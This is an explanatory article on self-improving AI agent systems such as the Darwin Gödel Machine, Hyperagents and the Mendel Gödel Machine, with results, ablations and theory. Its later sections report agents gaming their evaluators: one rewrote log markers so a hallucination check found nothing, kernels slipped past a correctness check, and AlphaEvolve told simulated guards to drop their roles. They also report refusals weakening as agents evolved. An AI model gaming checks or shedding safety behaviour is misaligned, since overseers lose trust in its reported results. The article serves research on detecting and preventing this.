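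Wang and colleagues gave each system the same starting agent and 800 tests. On SWE-bench, GPT-5 wrote the edits and GPT-5 mini attempted the tasks. On Polyglot, they used a large and a small Qwen3-Coder model.

| System | SWE-bench (60 tasks) | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting agent | 40.0% | | 20.3% | |
| SICA | 50.0% | stopped by errors | 25.4% | 572 |
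| DGM | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

HGM solved 34 SWE-bench tasks to the DGM's 32, a difference that could easily be luck. The difference in computing time is much larger, but it is little evidence of how well HGM chooses lineages, because all three systems had the same number of tests. HGM starts a new edit or test whenever a processor becomes free, so it waits less. Fu and colleagues found that this kind of parallel running also accounted for most of SIFT's speed-up.

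All these experiments together cost about $5,000, compared with $22,000 for the original DGM's SWE-bench run, though with cheaper models.

In a longer run of 8,000 tests on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, HGM raised GPT-5 mini's score from 53.2% to 61.4%. A better check is its score on 207 tasks the search hadn't used, from the related benchmark SWE-bench Lite. That score rose from 34.8% to 40.1%, compared with 39.6% for SWE-agent, a leading human-designed scaffold, using the same model. This makes Wang and colleagues' claim of "human-level" design reasonable in a limited sense, although HGM's agent solved only one more task than SWE-agent.

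### What the Mendel Gödel Machine compares

The DGM and HGM typically base each edit on one failed task. *Mendel Gödel Machine*, released in August 2026, argues that a single failure is ambiguous because it may come from a flaw in the agent or from something peculiar to that task. The archive already holds logs of many other attempts, so MGM uses them as evidence without running more tests. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) had already pooled the histories of several parents before each edit.

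MGM has three kinds of edit:

- **Clonal mutation** is the usual method, based on one failure.
- **Reaction-norm mutation** compares the same agent's attempts at two tasks, at least one of which it failed. The agent looks for a weakness that recurs. In biology, a reaction norm is the range of traits that one genotype produces in different environments.
- **Cross-lineage hybridization** compares attempts at the same task by agents from two lineages. If only one succeeded, the other uses the successful log as a guide for editing its own code. If both failed, the system edits the agent from the better lineage.

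When all three are possible, MGM picks clonal mutation 10% of the time and each of the other two 45% of the time. Despite the name, hybridization doesn't splice code from one agent into another.

In one example, several agents had failed a programming exercise about chess queens. One lineage then learned to treat tests as exact specifications of names, values and error messages, and solved the exercise. Hybridization passed this habit to an agent in another lineage, and that agent's child also solved it.

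A simple model in the paper shows why comparisons might help. Suppose an agent has 100 components, and each task needs five of them. If one faulty component caused a failure, an editor who sees only that failure has a 20% chance of picking the right component from the five. If the same fault caused a second failure, the faulty component must be one that both tasks need. On average there are only 1 + 16/99 ≈ 1.16 of those, so the chance rises to at least 86%. But if the two failures have different causes, the comparison can mislead the editor. In the paper's simulations, MGM's advantage disappears when comparisons don't make edits more accurate.

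The model also assumes that editors make good use of the evidence they see. Rong He tested this on 145 of the DGM's edits, for which the editor was shown one of the parent's failed tasks, picked at random. The edits fixed that task 8.3% of the time and the parent's other failures 11.6% of the time, so showing a particular failure gave no detectable advantage. The evidence may still have been useful, because the DGM's edits are meant to be general improvements, and an edit equally likely to fix any failure would show no such advantage. In a separate experiment with a small Qwen model, showing the failure itself instead of a similar one raised the repair rate by 20 percentage points.

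### MGM's results and ablations

*Mendel Gödel Machine* compares MGM with HGM using the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, 200 tests and 24 new agents per run. The last three rows show how well the resulting agents did on other benchmarks or with another model.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | HGM | MGM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified (60 tasks) | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot (60 tasks) | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
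| SWE-bench Pro, after evolving on Polyglot | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, after evolving on Polyglot | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.0% | 70.0% | 75.0% |

MGM leads by only three tasks on SWE-bench Verified, but its lead on Polyglot is too large to come from measurement luck alone. The winning agent also solved 210 of the 225 exercises (93.3%) in the full benchmark. Both searches took about the same time and used similar numbers of tokens for their edits.

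The ablations are harder to interpret. Without reaction-norm mutation, the Polyglot score fell to 79.7%, and without hybridization it fell to 74.6%. HGM, which has neither, scored 77.9%. Adding hybridization alone to HGM's method therefore gained 1.8 points and adding reaction-norm mutation alone lost 3.3, while adding both gained more than 15. The two may work much better together, or the full version may have had a lucky run. The experiments used few random seeds, as the paper acknowledges, so they can't rule out a lucky run.

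MGM can test agents more often on tasks that some agent has already failed, which should make comparisons between lineages more common. This part of the design also had no effect in these experiments, because the weight for such tasks was 1.0, the same as for any other task.

The benefit also depends on the model. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, a larger model specialized for programming, MGM raised the SWE-bench score from 33.3% to 41.7%, while HGM reached 40.0%, one task fewer. The paper attributes the smaller gains to the model's weaker general reasoning, but the two models also started from very different scores, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

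## Hyperagents, which can rewrite how they improve

In the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) and its close successors, people wrote the procedure that decides what an agent should change about itself, and the agent can't edit that procedure. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) moved that procedure into the code that the agent can rewrite. Jenny Zhang and Jeff Clune had worked on the DGM, and several of their co-authors on *Hyperagents* worked at Meta. Meta's publication page, *HyperAgents* (2026), is dated 24 March, and the results below come from a revision dated 3 November.

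### The step that people wrote by hand

The DGM's fixed procedure is a long prompt about coding agents and GitHub issues, which the model o1 follows to propose each change. Getting better at its task can still make the DGM better at improving itself, but only when that task is coding. Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent that learned to write better poems would be no better at finding and fixing faults in its own code.

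Hyperagents lets one agent edit itself. Adding a third agent to improve the procedure wouldn't solve the problem, because someone would have to write that agent's procedure, and the same would be true of every further agent.

### One program with two agents

A hyperagent is a single Python program that contains a task agent and a meta agent. The task agent does the work that the evaluator scores, such as judging a research paper. The meta agent edits the program, including the meta agent's own code.

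The first hyperagent is deliberately simple. Its task agent makes one call to a language model and returns the response. Its meta agent can run shell commands and edit files. It receives the locations of the code and the earlier test results, along with the number of rounds remaining. Its one-line instruction is to modify any part of the code.

Each round resembles a round of the DGM, except that the parent's meta agent decides what to change in the new copy, and the evaluator scores only that copy's task agent. A better meta agent therefore spreads only if it produces task agents that score well.

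The parent-selection rule differs from the DGM's only in its midpoint, which is the average score of the three best agents instead of a fixed 50%. With the fixed midpoint, agents that score 90% and 80% get almost the same first factor (0.98 and 0.95). If the top three average 90%, the new rule gives them 0.50 and 0.27, so it still favours the better agent late in a run.

A hyperagent can change its prompts, tools, memory, error handling and number of model calls. These parts stay fixed:

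- the language model's weights
- the tasks and the evaluator
- the number of rounds and the time limit for each
- the parent-selection rule, except in one trial

A hyperagent can edit much more than a DGM agent can, but less than Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which could rewrite any of its software. Other researchers have since included the evaluator in the improvement loop. Wen and colleagues describe the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which evolves agents and their evaluators together, and Escher-Loop, whose benchmark changes as the agents improve.

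### Papers, robots and code

The team ran each method five times and reported the median score on test tasks that the search had not used. In the main experiment, each run lasted 100 rounds and worked on two kinds of task at once.

In paper review, the agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a leading conference accepted it. In robot reward design, the agent writes a reward function, which is code that scores a robot's movements, and the system uses it to train a simulated four-legged robot. The agents practised on rewards for walking forward. In the test, they had to write a reward that makes the robot raise its body as high as possible.

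The table gives the medians, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses.

| Method | Paper review | Robot rewards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| DGM, customized by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| Original DGM | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Starting meta agent makes every edit | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
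| No archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Human-designed solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The agents learned less about judging papers than the rise from 0.0 to 0.710 in paper review suggests. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in a format the evaluator couldn't read. One evolved agent that accepted 99% of the papers was right 49% of the time, so a reviewer with no judgement scores about 0.5 once its answers are readable. The remaining 0.2 is a real gain in predicting decisions, although the language model may have seen some of those decisions in training, since the conferences published them.

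The robot result is easier to interpret. A reward for height alone produces a robot that stands as tall as it can, which scores 0.348. A robot that crouches and then jumps gets higher, but the reward has to encourage it to lower its body first. Hyperagents almost always found a reward that led to jumping, while the customized DGM often found only rewards that led to standing tall.

The researchers customized the DGM by rewriting its fixed prompt to suit the new tasks. Hyperagents had a higher median than the customized DGM on both tasks, but neither difference was statistically significant. This lack of significance is only weak evidence that the two methods are equally good, because with five pairs of runs, the exact form of the team's test can reach significance only if one method wins all five. Hyperagents clearly worked without the human customization, but may or may not have outperformed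 the customized DGM.

Hyperagents raised the score on the full Polyglot coding benchmark from 0.084 to 0.267 in 80 rounds. This gain is similar to the DGM's, and it did not require a prompt written for coding.

### What the ablations leave open

Two rows of the table are ablations. In one, the starting meta agent makes every edit, so the meta agent can't improve. In the other, each new hyperagent replaces the one before it, so there is no archive. Hyperagents beat both ablations on both tasks by a statistically significant margin.

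The paper-review ablations mostly show whether a run got past the format problem. Without the archive, at least three of the five runs scored zero, but at least one reached 0.56. An agent that judges none of its first ten papers correctly does not go on to the full set of tests for either kind of task, so an unreadable format can hold back progress on the robot tasks too.

As in the DGM's ablations, the version without an archive doesn't select by score either, so its failure doesn't show that a hill climber would fail. This time the team didn't test a version that always edits the top scorer.

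The team also compared methods by number of rounds, although an evolved agent may use more model calls per round than the starting agent. A 100-round run used about 84 million tokens, 33 million of them for writing edits. Hyperagents still needs to be compared, at the same budget, with test-time scaling, which uses more computing on each answer. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) made this comparison for evolved scaffolds. They had no consistent advantage and carried over poorly to new tasks, according to the summary in *Dalek* (2026).

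### Measuring the skill of improving

A high task score doesn't show that an agent has become better at making improvements. To measure this separately, Zhang and colleagues define improvement@k, or imp@k:

imp@k(*M*, *A*, *G*, *T*) = max Evaluate(*A*′, *T*) − Evaluate(*A*, *T*)

*M* is a meta agent, *A* is the task agent it starts from, *G* is the search method and *T* is a set of tasks. The maximum is over the task agents *A*′ that *M* produces in *k* attempts. *M* stays fixed. If *A* scores 0.20 and the best of 50 new agents scores 0.50, imp@50 is 0.30. In the experiments, the team used one set of tasks to pick the best agent and another to measure its score, which avoids rewarding a lucky result.

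The measure counts every point equally, so going from 0.0 to 0.1 counts as much as going from 0.7 to 0.8, even though the second gain is usually harder.

The team used imp@50 to test whether the skill carries over to a new subject. They took hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robot rewards and had them build graders for solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. A grader has to choose, from four possible marks, the one a human expert gave.

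They chose one hyperagent from each earlier run by its descendants' average improvement over it, with less weight for distant descendants. An improvement one generation later counts at 60%, and one two generations later at 36%. Suppose an agent scores 0.40, its two children score 0.50 and 0.40, and a grandchild scores 0.60. The agent's growth score is (0.6 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0 + 0.36 × 0.20)/3 = 0.044. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's estimate is also based on an agent's family, but it uses the family's average success instead of the descendants' improvement over the agent.

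The starting meta agent and the agents from the customized DGM both had a median imp@50 of 0.0 on the grading task, while the transferred hyperagents had a median of 0.630.

A transferred hyperagent includes both its task agent and its meta agent, and either could explain the gain. To separate their effects, the team reviewed every edit in a hyperagent's lineage and undid those that affected one part or the other.

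| Transferred part | imp@50 in each of five runs | Median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.63 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent. This is the most direct evidence so far that a system of this kind can get better at improving agents, and that this skill isn't tied to one subject. The DGM's experiments didn't isolate that skill as cleanly.

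It is less clear how sophisticated the skill is. The starting grader also scored zero because of its output format, and in five runs of 50 rounds the starting meta agent almost never fixed this. The evolved meta agents had learned to read the test results before making changes, which might be enough to find a format error. A stronger language model might do that without evolution, which would make the gain smaller.

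One later experiment avoided the format problem by giving a transferred meta agent a working grader to improve, the human-designed ProofAutoGrader. After 200 rounds of search, the grader's score had risen from 0.670 to 0.700 on the test set and from 0.561 to 0.601 on the full benchmark. The new grader was better at giving intermediate marks but recognized fewer of the fully correct solutions. The paper reports no matching run with the starting meta agent, so the experiment doesn't show how much the evolved one contributed.

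### Does the improvement build up?

If improvements compound, a hyperagent that has already evolved on other subjects should keep its lead as it continues to evolve. Transferred hyperagents that continued to modify themselves for 200 rounds on the grading task reached a median of 0.640, while hyperagents that started from scratch reached 0.610. The difference wasn't significant.

So the inherited skill saved time, but there is little sign that it led to better final agents. The transferred version had already reached 0.630 in 50 rounds with its meta agent frozen. It would take a further comparison with equal numbers of rounds to tell whether self-modification added anything after that, but these figures look more like a plateau than acceleration.

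### The tools that hyperagents built

Nobody told the meta agent to keep records, yet the evolved versions wrote code for several kinds of record-keeping and planning:

- a performance tracker, which compares the average score of the last five generations with that of the five before
- a memory file for conclusions and plans, which later meta agents read before editing
- a check for one-sided answers, such as accepting nearly every paper
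- advice that depends on the rounds remaining, with major redesigns early and bug fixes near the end

In one run, the memory file recorded that generation 55 was right about 63% of papers but was too harsh, and that generation 64 was right about 61% and was better balanced. Generation 66 accepted 94% of papers, and its accuracy fell to 52%. According to the next entry, the cause was wording that had made the reviewer too lenient, and the planned fix was explicit criteria for rejection. Telling the reviewer to be rigorous had not reliably helped, and an earlier generation had then noted that "structured processes, not attitude instructions" work for language models.

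These edits are far from blind in Simonton's sense, since the meta agent reasons from a diagnosis to a predicted effect, but the diagnosis can still be wrong. On 100 papers, a gap between 63% and 61% could easily be chance, yet the file lists generation 55 as the most accurate, and later edits build on that.

The tools are also standard engineering practice and would have appeared often in the language model's training data. Zhang and colleagues credit the memory and the tracker with much of the success in the transfer experiment, but they didn't test this by removing either one.

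### Letting the system choose its parents

In a preliminary trial, hyperagents could also edit how parents were selected. Selection was random at first, and in each round the newest hyperagent picked parents using the rule in its own code. The scores below are averages over paper review and robot rewards, for the median of five runs.

| Parent selection | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Random throughout | 0.428 (0.407–0.432) |
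| Random at first, then editable | 0.491 (0.387–0.512) |
| The team's own rule | 0.532 (0.384–0.586) |

None of the differences was significant. In every run, the system soon wrote a version of a textbook rule called upper confidence bound (UCB). The rule adds a bonus to each agent's score, equal to a weight times √(ln(*N* + 1)/(*n* + 1)), where *N* is the total number of children in the archive and *n* is the number the agent has. With 50 children in the archive, the bonus is 1.98 times the weight for an agent with no children and 0.63 times the weight for an agent with nine. Later versions added more terms, and some raised the bonus when progress stalled.

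The system thus rediscovered known methods but didn't improve on a good human-designed rule. The team suspects that the system's rules became too complicated and sensitive. Giving control to the newest agent is also risky, because one bad edit can misdirect the whole search in the next round.

Random selection scored about 80% as high as the team's rule. In this experiment, having an archive to branch from may have mattered more than choosing carefully within it.

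### An outside test

*SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested Hyperagents and two other methods on six computer games, revising the agent after each game it played, and classified the changes that each method kept. None of the 345 changes from Hyperagents affected the meta agent, which controls how the system improves, although Hyperagents allows edits to any of the code.

They also built a variant that explicitly allowed such changes and started from an existing scaffold. On a combat game, the original scaffold scored 0.751. Evolution raised this to 1.207 with a fixed improver and 1.326 with an editable one, so the fixed improver achieved about four-fifths of the larger gain. Standard Hyperagents scored 1.433 on the same game, also without changing its improver. The comparison covers only one game and gives no error ranges, so it leaves the benefit of an editable improver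 uncertain.

Hyperagents improved on new instances in five of the six games, but when Xu and colleagues moved an agent to a different game that needed the same main ability, it did better than the starting agent in only two of six cases.

### Could the improvement be unbounded?

The Hyperagents paper says that the system could support accelerating progress on any computable task. This claim rests on Python's ability to express any computable procedure, so a hyperagent could in principle turn itself into any program. But the search may not find a suitable program even if one exists.

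Zhang and colleagues say that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". Progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds. They suspect that the fixed tasks and evaluator limited progress, and suggest letting these evolve too.

A theorem by Chien-Ping Lu sets a limit of another kind. It appears in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, the 2026 paper with the example of the learner and the teacher. Let *D* be a yes-or-no problem with infinitely many cases, such as whether a number is prime, and let *A* be all the outside information that the agent can consult. Lu proves:

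Suppose a program with access to *A* can compute every step of an agent's self-revision. If the process always stops with the right answer to *D*, then an ordinary program with access to *A* can also solve *D*.

The proof works by simulation. An ordinary program can store the entire agent as data, including its meta agent. It carries out the first revision, uses the revised meta agent to carry out the next, and continues until the agent produces an answer. The program's own code never changes, but it gives the same answers as the agent, however many times the agent rewrites itself.

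Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. This is the halting problem, and Lu's theorem implies that no amount of self-revision can produce a program that solves it. Including a language model in the agent doesn't change this if the model runs as an ordinary digital program.

New information can help the agent solve more problems, but it has to come from outside. Suppose a person secretly chooses heads or tails and the agent must name the choice. If everything the agent can observe is the same either way, no rewrite can guarantee the right answer, but one truthful message from the person can. Records of accepted papers similarly give Hyperagents outside information, since editing code can't reveal what conference reviewers decided.

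The theorem does not cover speed, cost or reliability, and Lu stresses that it does not limit practical improvement. In one of the paper's examples, an agent keeps adding answers to a table, so the number of questions it can answer instantly grows without limit, even though its original slow method could eventually have answered them all. A problem counts as solvable even if the program needs longer than the age of the universe to solve it, so an agent could become vastly more useful without gaining the ability to solve any problem it couldn't, in principle, solve at the start.

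The theorem is therefore compatible with the claim for Hyperagents, which covers only computable tasks. It rules out "unbounded" progress only if that means solving problems that no program can solve. Experiments will have to show whether progress speeds up or stalls.

*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) distinguishes searching faster from widening the range of possible solutions. In an experiment with small logic programs, a search that learned from counterexamples needed about 10 tests on average to find the right program, compared with 1,094 for a search that tried candidates in order. Both could reach the same 2,187 programs. When the rules allowed edits to only four of the seven logic gates, no search method could reach more than 81 programs.

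By this distinction, an editable meta agent makes the search faster but doesn't expand the set of possible task agents. The original DGM could already rewrite its agent into any Python program, but its fixed procedure for proposing changes made good changes hard to find outside coding.

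## When selection favours gaming the score

A system that keeps whatever scores well also keeps programs that raise their score without doing what it was meant to measure. This is *score gaming*, which the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) paper calls objective hacking. The paper describes a case that arose while the researchers were trying to make their agents more honest.

### A run meant to stop invented tool results

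In very long conversations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model inside the DGM's agents, sometimes wrote a tool call and its result as ordinary text instead of calling the tool. In one log, it reported that six tests had passed, although it had run none. The invented results stayed in the conversation, and Sakana AI says the agent later took them as proof that its changes worked.

Zhang and colleagues tried to remove this fault with a separate DGM run. Whenever an agent actually used a tool, its code put special markers in the log. A model that invents a tool result tends to copy the format it has seen, so a marker in the model's own text shows that the result was invented. Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks. On each task, it earned one point if it invented no tool results, and a second if it also used tools in every call to the model. The final score was the average across the three tasks,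 with a maximum of 2.0.

The run lasted 150 rounds. Agent 96 came second with 1.67, the average of, for example, two points on two tasks and one on the third. Its lineage first improved the records of tool use, then tried several remedies for invented results, such as deleting a reported result when the tool hadn't run. The model still invents results, but deleting them should keep the agent from relying on them.

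Agent 114 reached a perfect score of 2.0 after only two edits. The second edit replaced the marked log entries with a different format, although the agents had instructions to leave the markers alone. With no markers to find, the check reported no inventions, even though the agent hadn't solved the problem.

It isn't clear whether the agent meant to defeat the check. The agents couldn't see the checking functions, and a comment in the new code describes the change as a switch to a structured format, so it could have been ordinary tidying. Sakana AI calls the edit sabotage of the detector, which implies more intent than the evidence supports. Selection would have favoured the edit either way, because selection depends on the score and not on the reason for a change.

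Zhang and colleagues hid the checking functions because the agents gamed the score more often when they could read those functions. The paper gives no counts, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced a system that evolves kernels for NVIDIA's graphics chips. Language models translate code from PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, into CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, then try to make the result faster. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported speed-ups of up to 381 times. The median speed-up was 1.52 times on the 186 of 250 tasks where the new kernel at least matched PyTorch.

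Outside users soon tested the kernels. One measured a threefold slowdown instead of a speed-up, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*. Another, known as main_horse, helped identify a memory flaw in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check, so they could run very fast without producing the right answer. In a correction quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company apologized for its "oversight" and promised to revise the paper and its results.

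The amended report by Lange and colleagues says that the exploit worked in a small percentage of cases. Its abstract no longer mentions the 381-fold speedup, but it gives examples of 50-fold or more and still reports a median of 1.52. A few bogus kernels can easily supply the largest speedups while hardly changing the median.

In September, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) published a fuller revision, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. They ran a newer version of the system on 200 tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13 times, which fell to 1.49 times when they excluded the tasks with exploitable flaws. Some kernels had left out operations that made no difference on the test inputs, and some false speed-ups reached 50 to 120 times.

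Many of these flaws were in the benchmark, KernelBench, not in Sakana's own code. The benchmark's developers have since listed common tricks in Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*. In one, the model calls the library's ready-made operators instead of writing a kernel.

### Loopholes in mathematical evaluators

Georgiev and colleagues saw what they call a "cheating phenomenon" in their study of AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. One cause was that a program can't test a condition at infinitely many points. Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator checks it only at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function −sin²(10πx) is zero at all eleven points and negative everywhere between them, so it passes.

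An evaluator's numerical tolerance can also be exploited. The blog post *math discovery at scale*, by a member of the team, describes a search for polygons in which every vertex is equally far from four others. The first evaluator accepted too wide a range of distances as equal. With any fixed tolerance, points that are close enough together will pass, because all the distances between them are almost zero. The post calls AlphaEvolve "extremely good at locating 'exploits'" of this kind.

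Other loopholes came from using cheap language models inside the evaluator. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve evolved programs that had to identify a hidden mathematical function, partly by asking simple questions of a model that had access to it. Some questions led the model to mention the function in its reply, and the best programs got it to do this as quickly as possible. The team then restricted the model to answering "yes" or "no", which stopped the leaks, but the cheap model's answers were often wrong.

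In a logic puzzle, a program had to question three guards to find the door that hid $110. Language models played the guards, one of whom always lied. AlphaEvolve soon found a logically perfect strategy, but it earned only $83 on average because the guards misunderstood the convoluted questions. Clearer wording raised this to $94. Later programs told the guards to abandon their roles, and eventually earned the full $110. This time the gaming was deliberate, since AlphaEvolve proposed in its notes to attack the simulation instead of playing by the rules. The evaluator had also scored a correct solution below an exploit, so selection favoured the exploit.

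A score can also cover only part of the task. For a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the prompt asked for a method that works on a square grid of any size, but the team tested only sizes that are perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found the best tiling for all the perfect-square sizes, but its results for other sizes were inconsistent. This is hardly cheating, but anyone who looked only at the score would have thought the general problem was solved.

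### How a gamed score spreads through an archive

Suppose an archive holds ten agents without children, and each solves 40% of the tasks. One contains an edit that makes the evaluator report 90% for it. Under the DGM's parent-selection rule, this agent has a weight of 0.98 and the other nine have 0.27 each, so its chance of being the next parent is 29% instead of the 10% it would have without the edit. If it has a child that inherits the edit, there is a 38% chance that one of the two will be the next parent, compared with 14% if neither had the edit.

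The trick also hides real progress. If the evaluator reports 90% for every agent with the trick, a child that solves 50% of the tasks gets the same score as one that solves 30%. The DGM's selection rule excludes agents with perfect scores, which probably kept agent 114 from spreading its edit, but it would not exclude an agent whose trick yields 90%.

A hill climber would fare worse than the archive, because it would replace its current agent with the one that games the score and build only on that. The archive still contains the nine honest agents, so once someone notices the gaming, the system can delete the agent responsible and all its descendants, then continue from the rest. Sakana AI says the DGM's record of every change let the researchers catch agent 114 quickly.

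But a trick can also spread to programs that aren't descended from the first one to use it. The AI CUDA Engineer's prompts contain up to five earlier kernels that passed the correctness check, sorted from slowest to fastest, and can include kernels for related tasks. A kernel that passed by exploiting a flaw in the check could therefore appear as the best example for the model to imitate. To remove the trick completely, someone would have to check every kernel written from a prompt that included that kernel.

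Sakana AI released about 30,000 of the system's kernels and suggested using them to train language models, so later users also had to deal with any that gamed the test. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) describes how one team screened the kernels for 59 problems. For each problem, the team reviewed the fastest kernel labelled correct. If it gamed the test or only called PyTorch's own operators, they rejected it and reviewed the next fastest, which they could do only because the archive had kept the slower kernels.

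Longer searches seem to produce more gaming. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* analyses thousands of runs with three frontier models, in which the agents could see one set of tests and the researchers held back another. On KernelBench, 73.8% of the optimizations raised the visible score without any gain on the held-out tasks. On ALE-Bench, the collection of programming contests, 46.8% did. The share rose from 26.4% to 57.8% as the runs went from 10 steps to 100. These figures include every gain that failed to carry over, whether it came from overfitting, a lucky score or an exploit.

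### Does safety erode as agents change?

An agent can also lose good behaviour that its score doesn't measure. Coding benchmarks such as SWE-bench don't test whether an agent refuses harmful requests, so an edit that weakens refusals doesn't lower the agent's chance of being selected.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured safety before and after several kinds of self-improvement. The experiment closest to the DGM used AFlow, which searches for better workflows (the sequences of model calls an agent makes). AFlow started with a single call to Qwen2.5-72B and spent 20 rounds improving the workflow on programming exercises. In another experiment, the coding agent SE-Agent worked through SWE-bench three times and kept written lessons from its attempts. The researchers then gave both systems requests for harmful code.

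| System | Measure | Before | After | After adding a safety instruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AFlow | Requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| AFlow | Harmful requests that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |
| SE-Agent | Requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| SE-Agent | Harmful requests that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |

AFlow's final workflow generated three answers and combined them. The combining step tended to favour the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request could be the most harmful one. The DGM's best agent also writes up to three solutions and has a model pick one. Zhang and colleagues found no harmful behaviour when they monitored their agents and reviewed the code changes, but AFlow's workflow looked harmless, so a review of it might not have raised concerns either. The AFlow result comes from a single optimized workflow, and its model refused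 barely a third of the requests to begin with.

For SE-Agent, adding an instruction to treat the stored lessons as reference material, not as rules, restored only about a quarter of the lost refusals.

An agent can also learn from its memory to game its users' ratings. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of which actions had earned good feedback. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose actions that fitted this history but harmed the user or the business in more than 60% of cases. Without the history, they never did. Because the researchers wrote the histories by hand, the result shows that models will follow a bad lesson, but not how often they would learn one on their own. In a simulation of 100 customer conversations, an agent did learn one after behaving safely until about round 60, when a high rating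 for an unjustified refund led it to associate refunds with good ratings.

Self-training, which changes the model's weights, also made every model tested less safe, even when the training data contained nothing harmful. Additional safety training raised one model's rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before self-training.

The study's figures on tools are weaker evidence of erosion. Eight models built a tool for one task and reused it in a second task where security mattered, and on average 65.5% of the attempts were unsafe. The study has no baseline for this figure, so it may just reflect how often these models write insecure code. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may behave differently.

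### Safeguards and the evidence for them

The DGM's agents ran in sandboxes, isolated environments with strict time limits and restricted internet access. A sandbox limits the damage a bad edit can do, but it doesn't stop an agent from gaming its score, as agent 114 did.

Another common precaution is to keep the evaluator outside the code that evolves. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), on a mathematical use of AlphaEvolve, calls this separation crucial. The DGM's checking functions were also separate, but they relied on markers written by the agent's own code. The check would have been harder to defeat if the sandbox had recorded the tool calls, because edits to the agent could not have changed that record.

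Hiding the tests helps, according to Zhang and colleagues, but it isn't enough. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) examined 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for command-line agents. Frontier models could game 323 of them (16%) when given only the task description. The team proposes automatically finding and repairing flaws that allow gaming before a benchmark is used to rank or train agents.

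Held-out tasks reveal solutions that work only on the tests used in the search. In Sakana's September paper, some kernels for simple operations lost much of their advantage on input sizes not used in the search, while those for part of a larger image-recognition network kept theirs. But new tasks don't expose a trick that works on every task. Agent 114's edit disabled the check, so it would probably have scored perfectly on any new tasks.

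A second, independent check can catch such tricks, and in mathematics it can be exact. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes a search for a better bound on how fast the number of operations needed to multiply large matrices must grow with their size. A separate program then converted the solution to exact fractions and recalculated everything. It rounded each logarithm in the direction that could only make the result more cautious, so rounding errors couldn't produce a false record.

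Checks by language models are less reliable. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* tested a step in which the agent criticizes its own work, triggered either at random or by a large jump in its score. In some cases this reduced gaming on KernelBench by 17 to 19 percentage points, but it had no consistent benefit on ALE-Bench and made gaming more common in some settings. Sakana's September system also uses language models to screen kernels before testing. The models were 73% to 82% accurate, depending on the kind of error, but the team tuned them to catch faulty code rather than deliberate tricks.

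People found both the missing markers and the flaw in the AI CUDA Engineer's evaluator, but they found the flaw only after Sakana had published its results. Reviewers can't read all 30,000 kernels, but they can start with the highest scores and the largest sudden gains, where successful exploits are most likely to appear.

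## What the cases imply for deliberate self-redesign

An AI that redesigned itself deliberately would predict what a change will do before making it. The systems in the table differ in how much information their proposers have in advance.

| System | Who proposes a change | What the proposer knows | What decides whether the change survives | What people keep fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
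| Gödel machine (theory) | A proof searcher | Axioms about the hardware, the environment and the goal | A proof that switching now is better than carrying on | Nothing, once the machine starts |
| FunSearch | A language model | Two earlier functions | Valid output, then the score | Skeleton, evaluator, model |
| AlphaEvolve | Two language models | The problem, earlier programs and their scores | The scores and the archive's rules | Unmarked code, evaluator, models |
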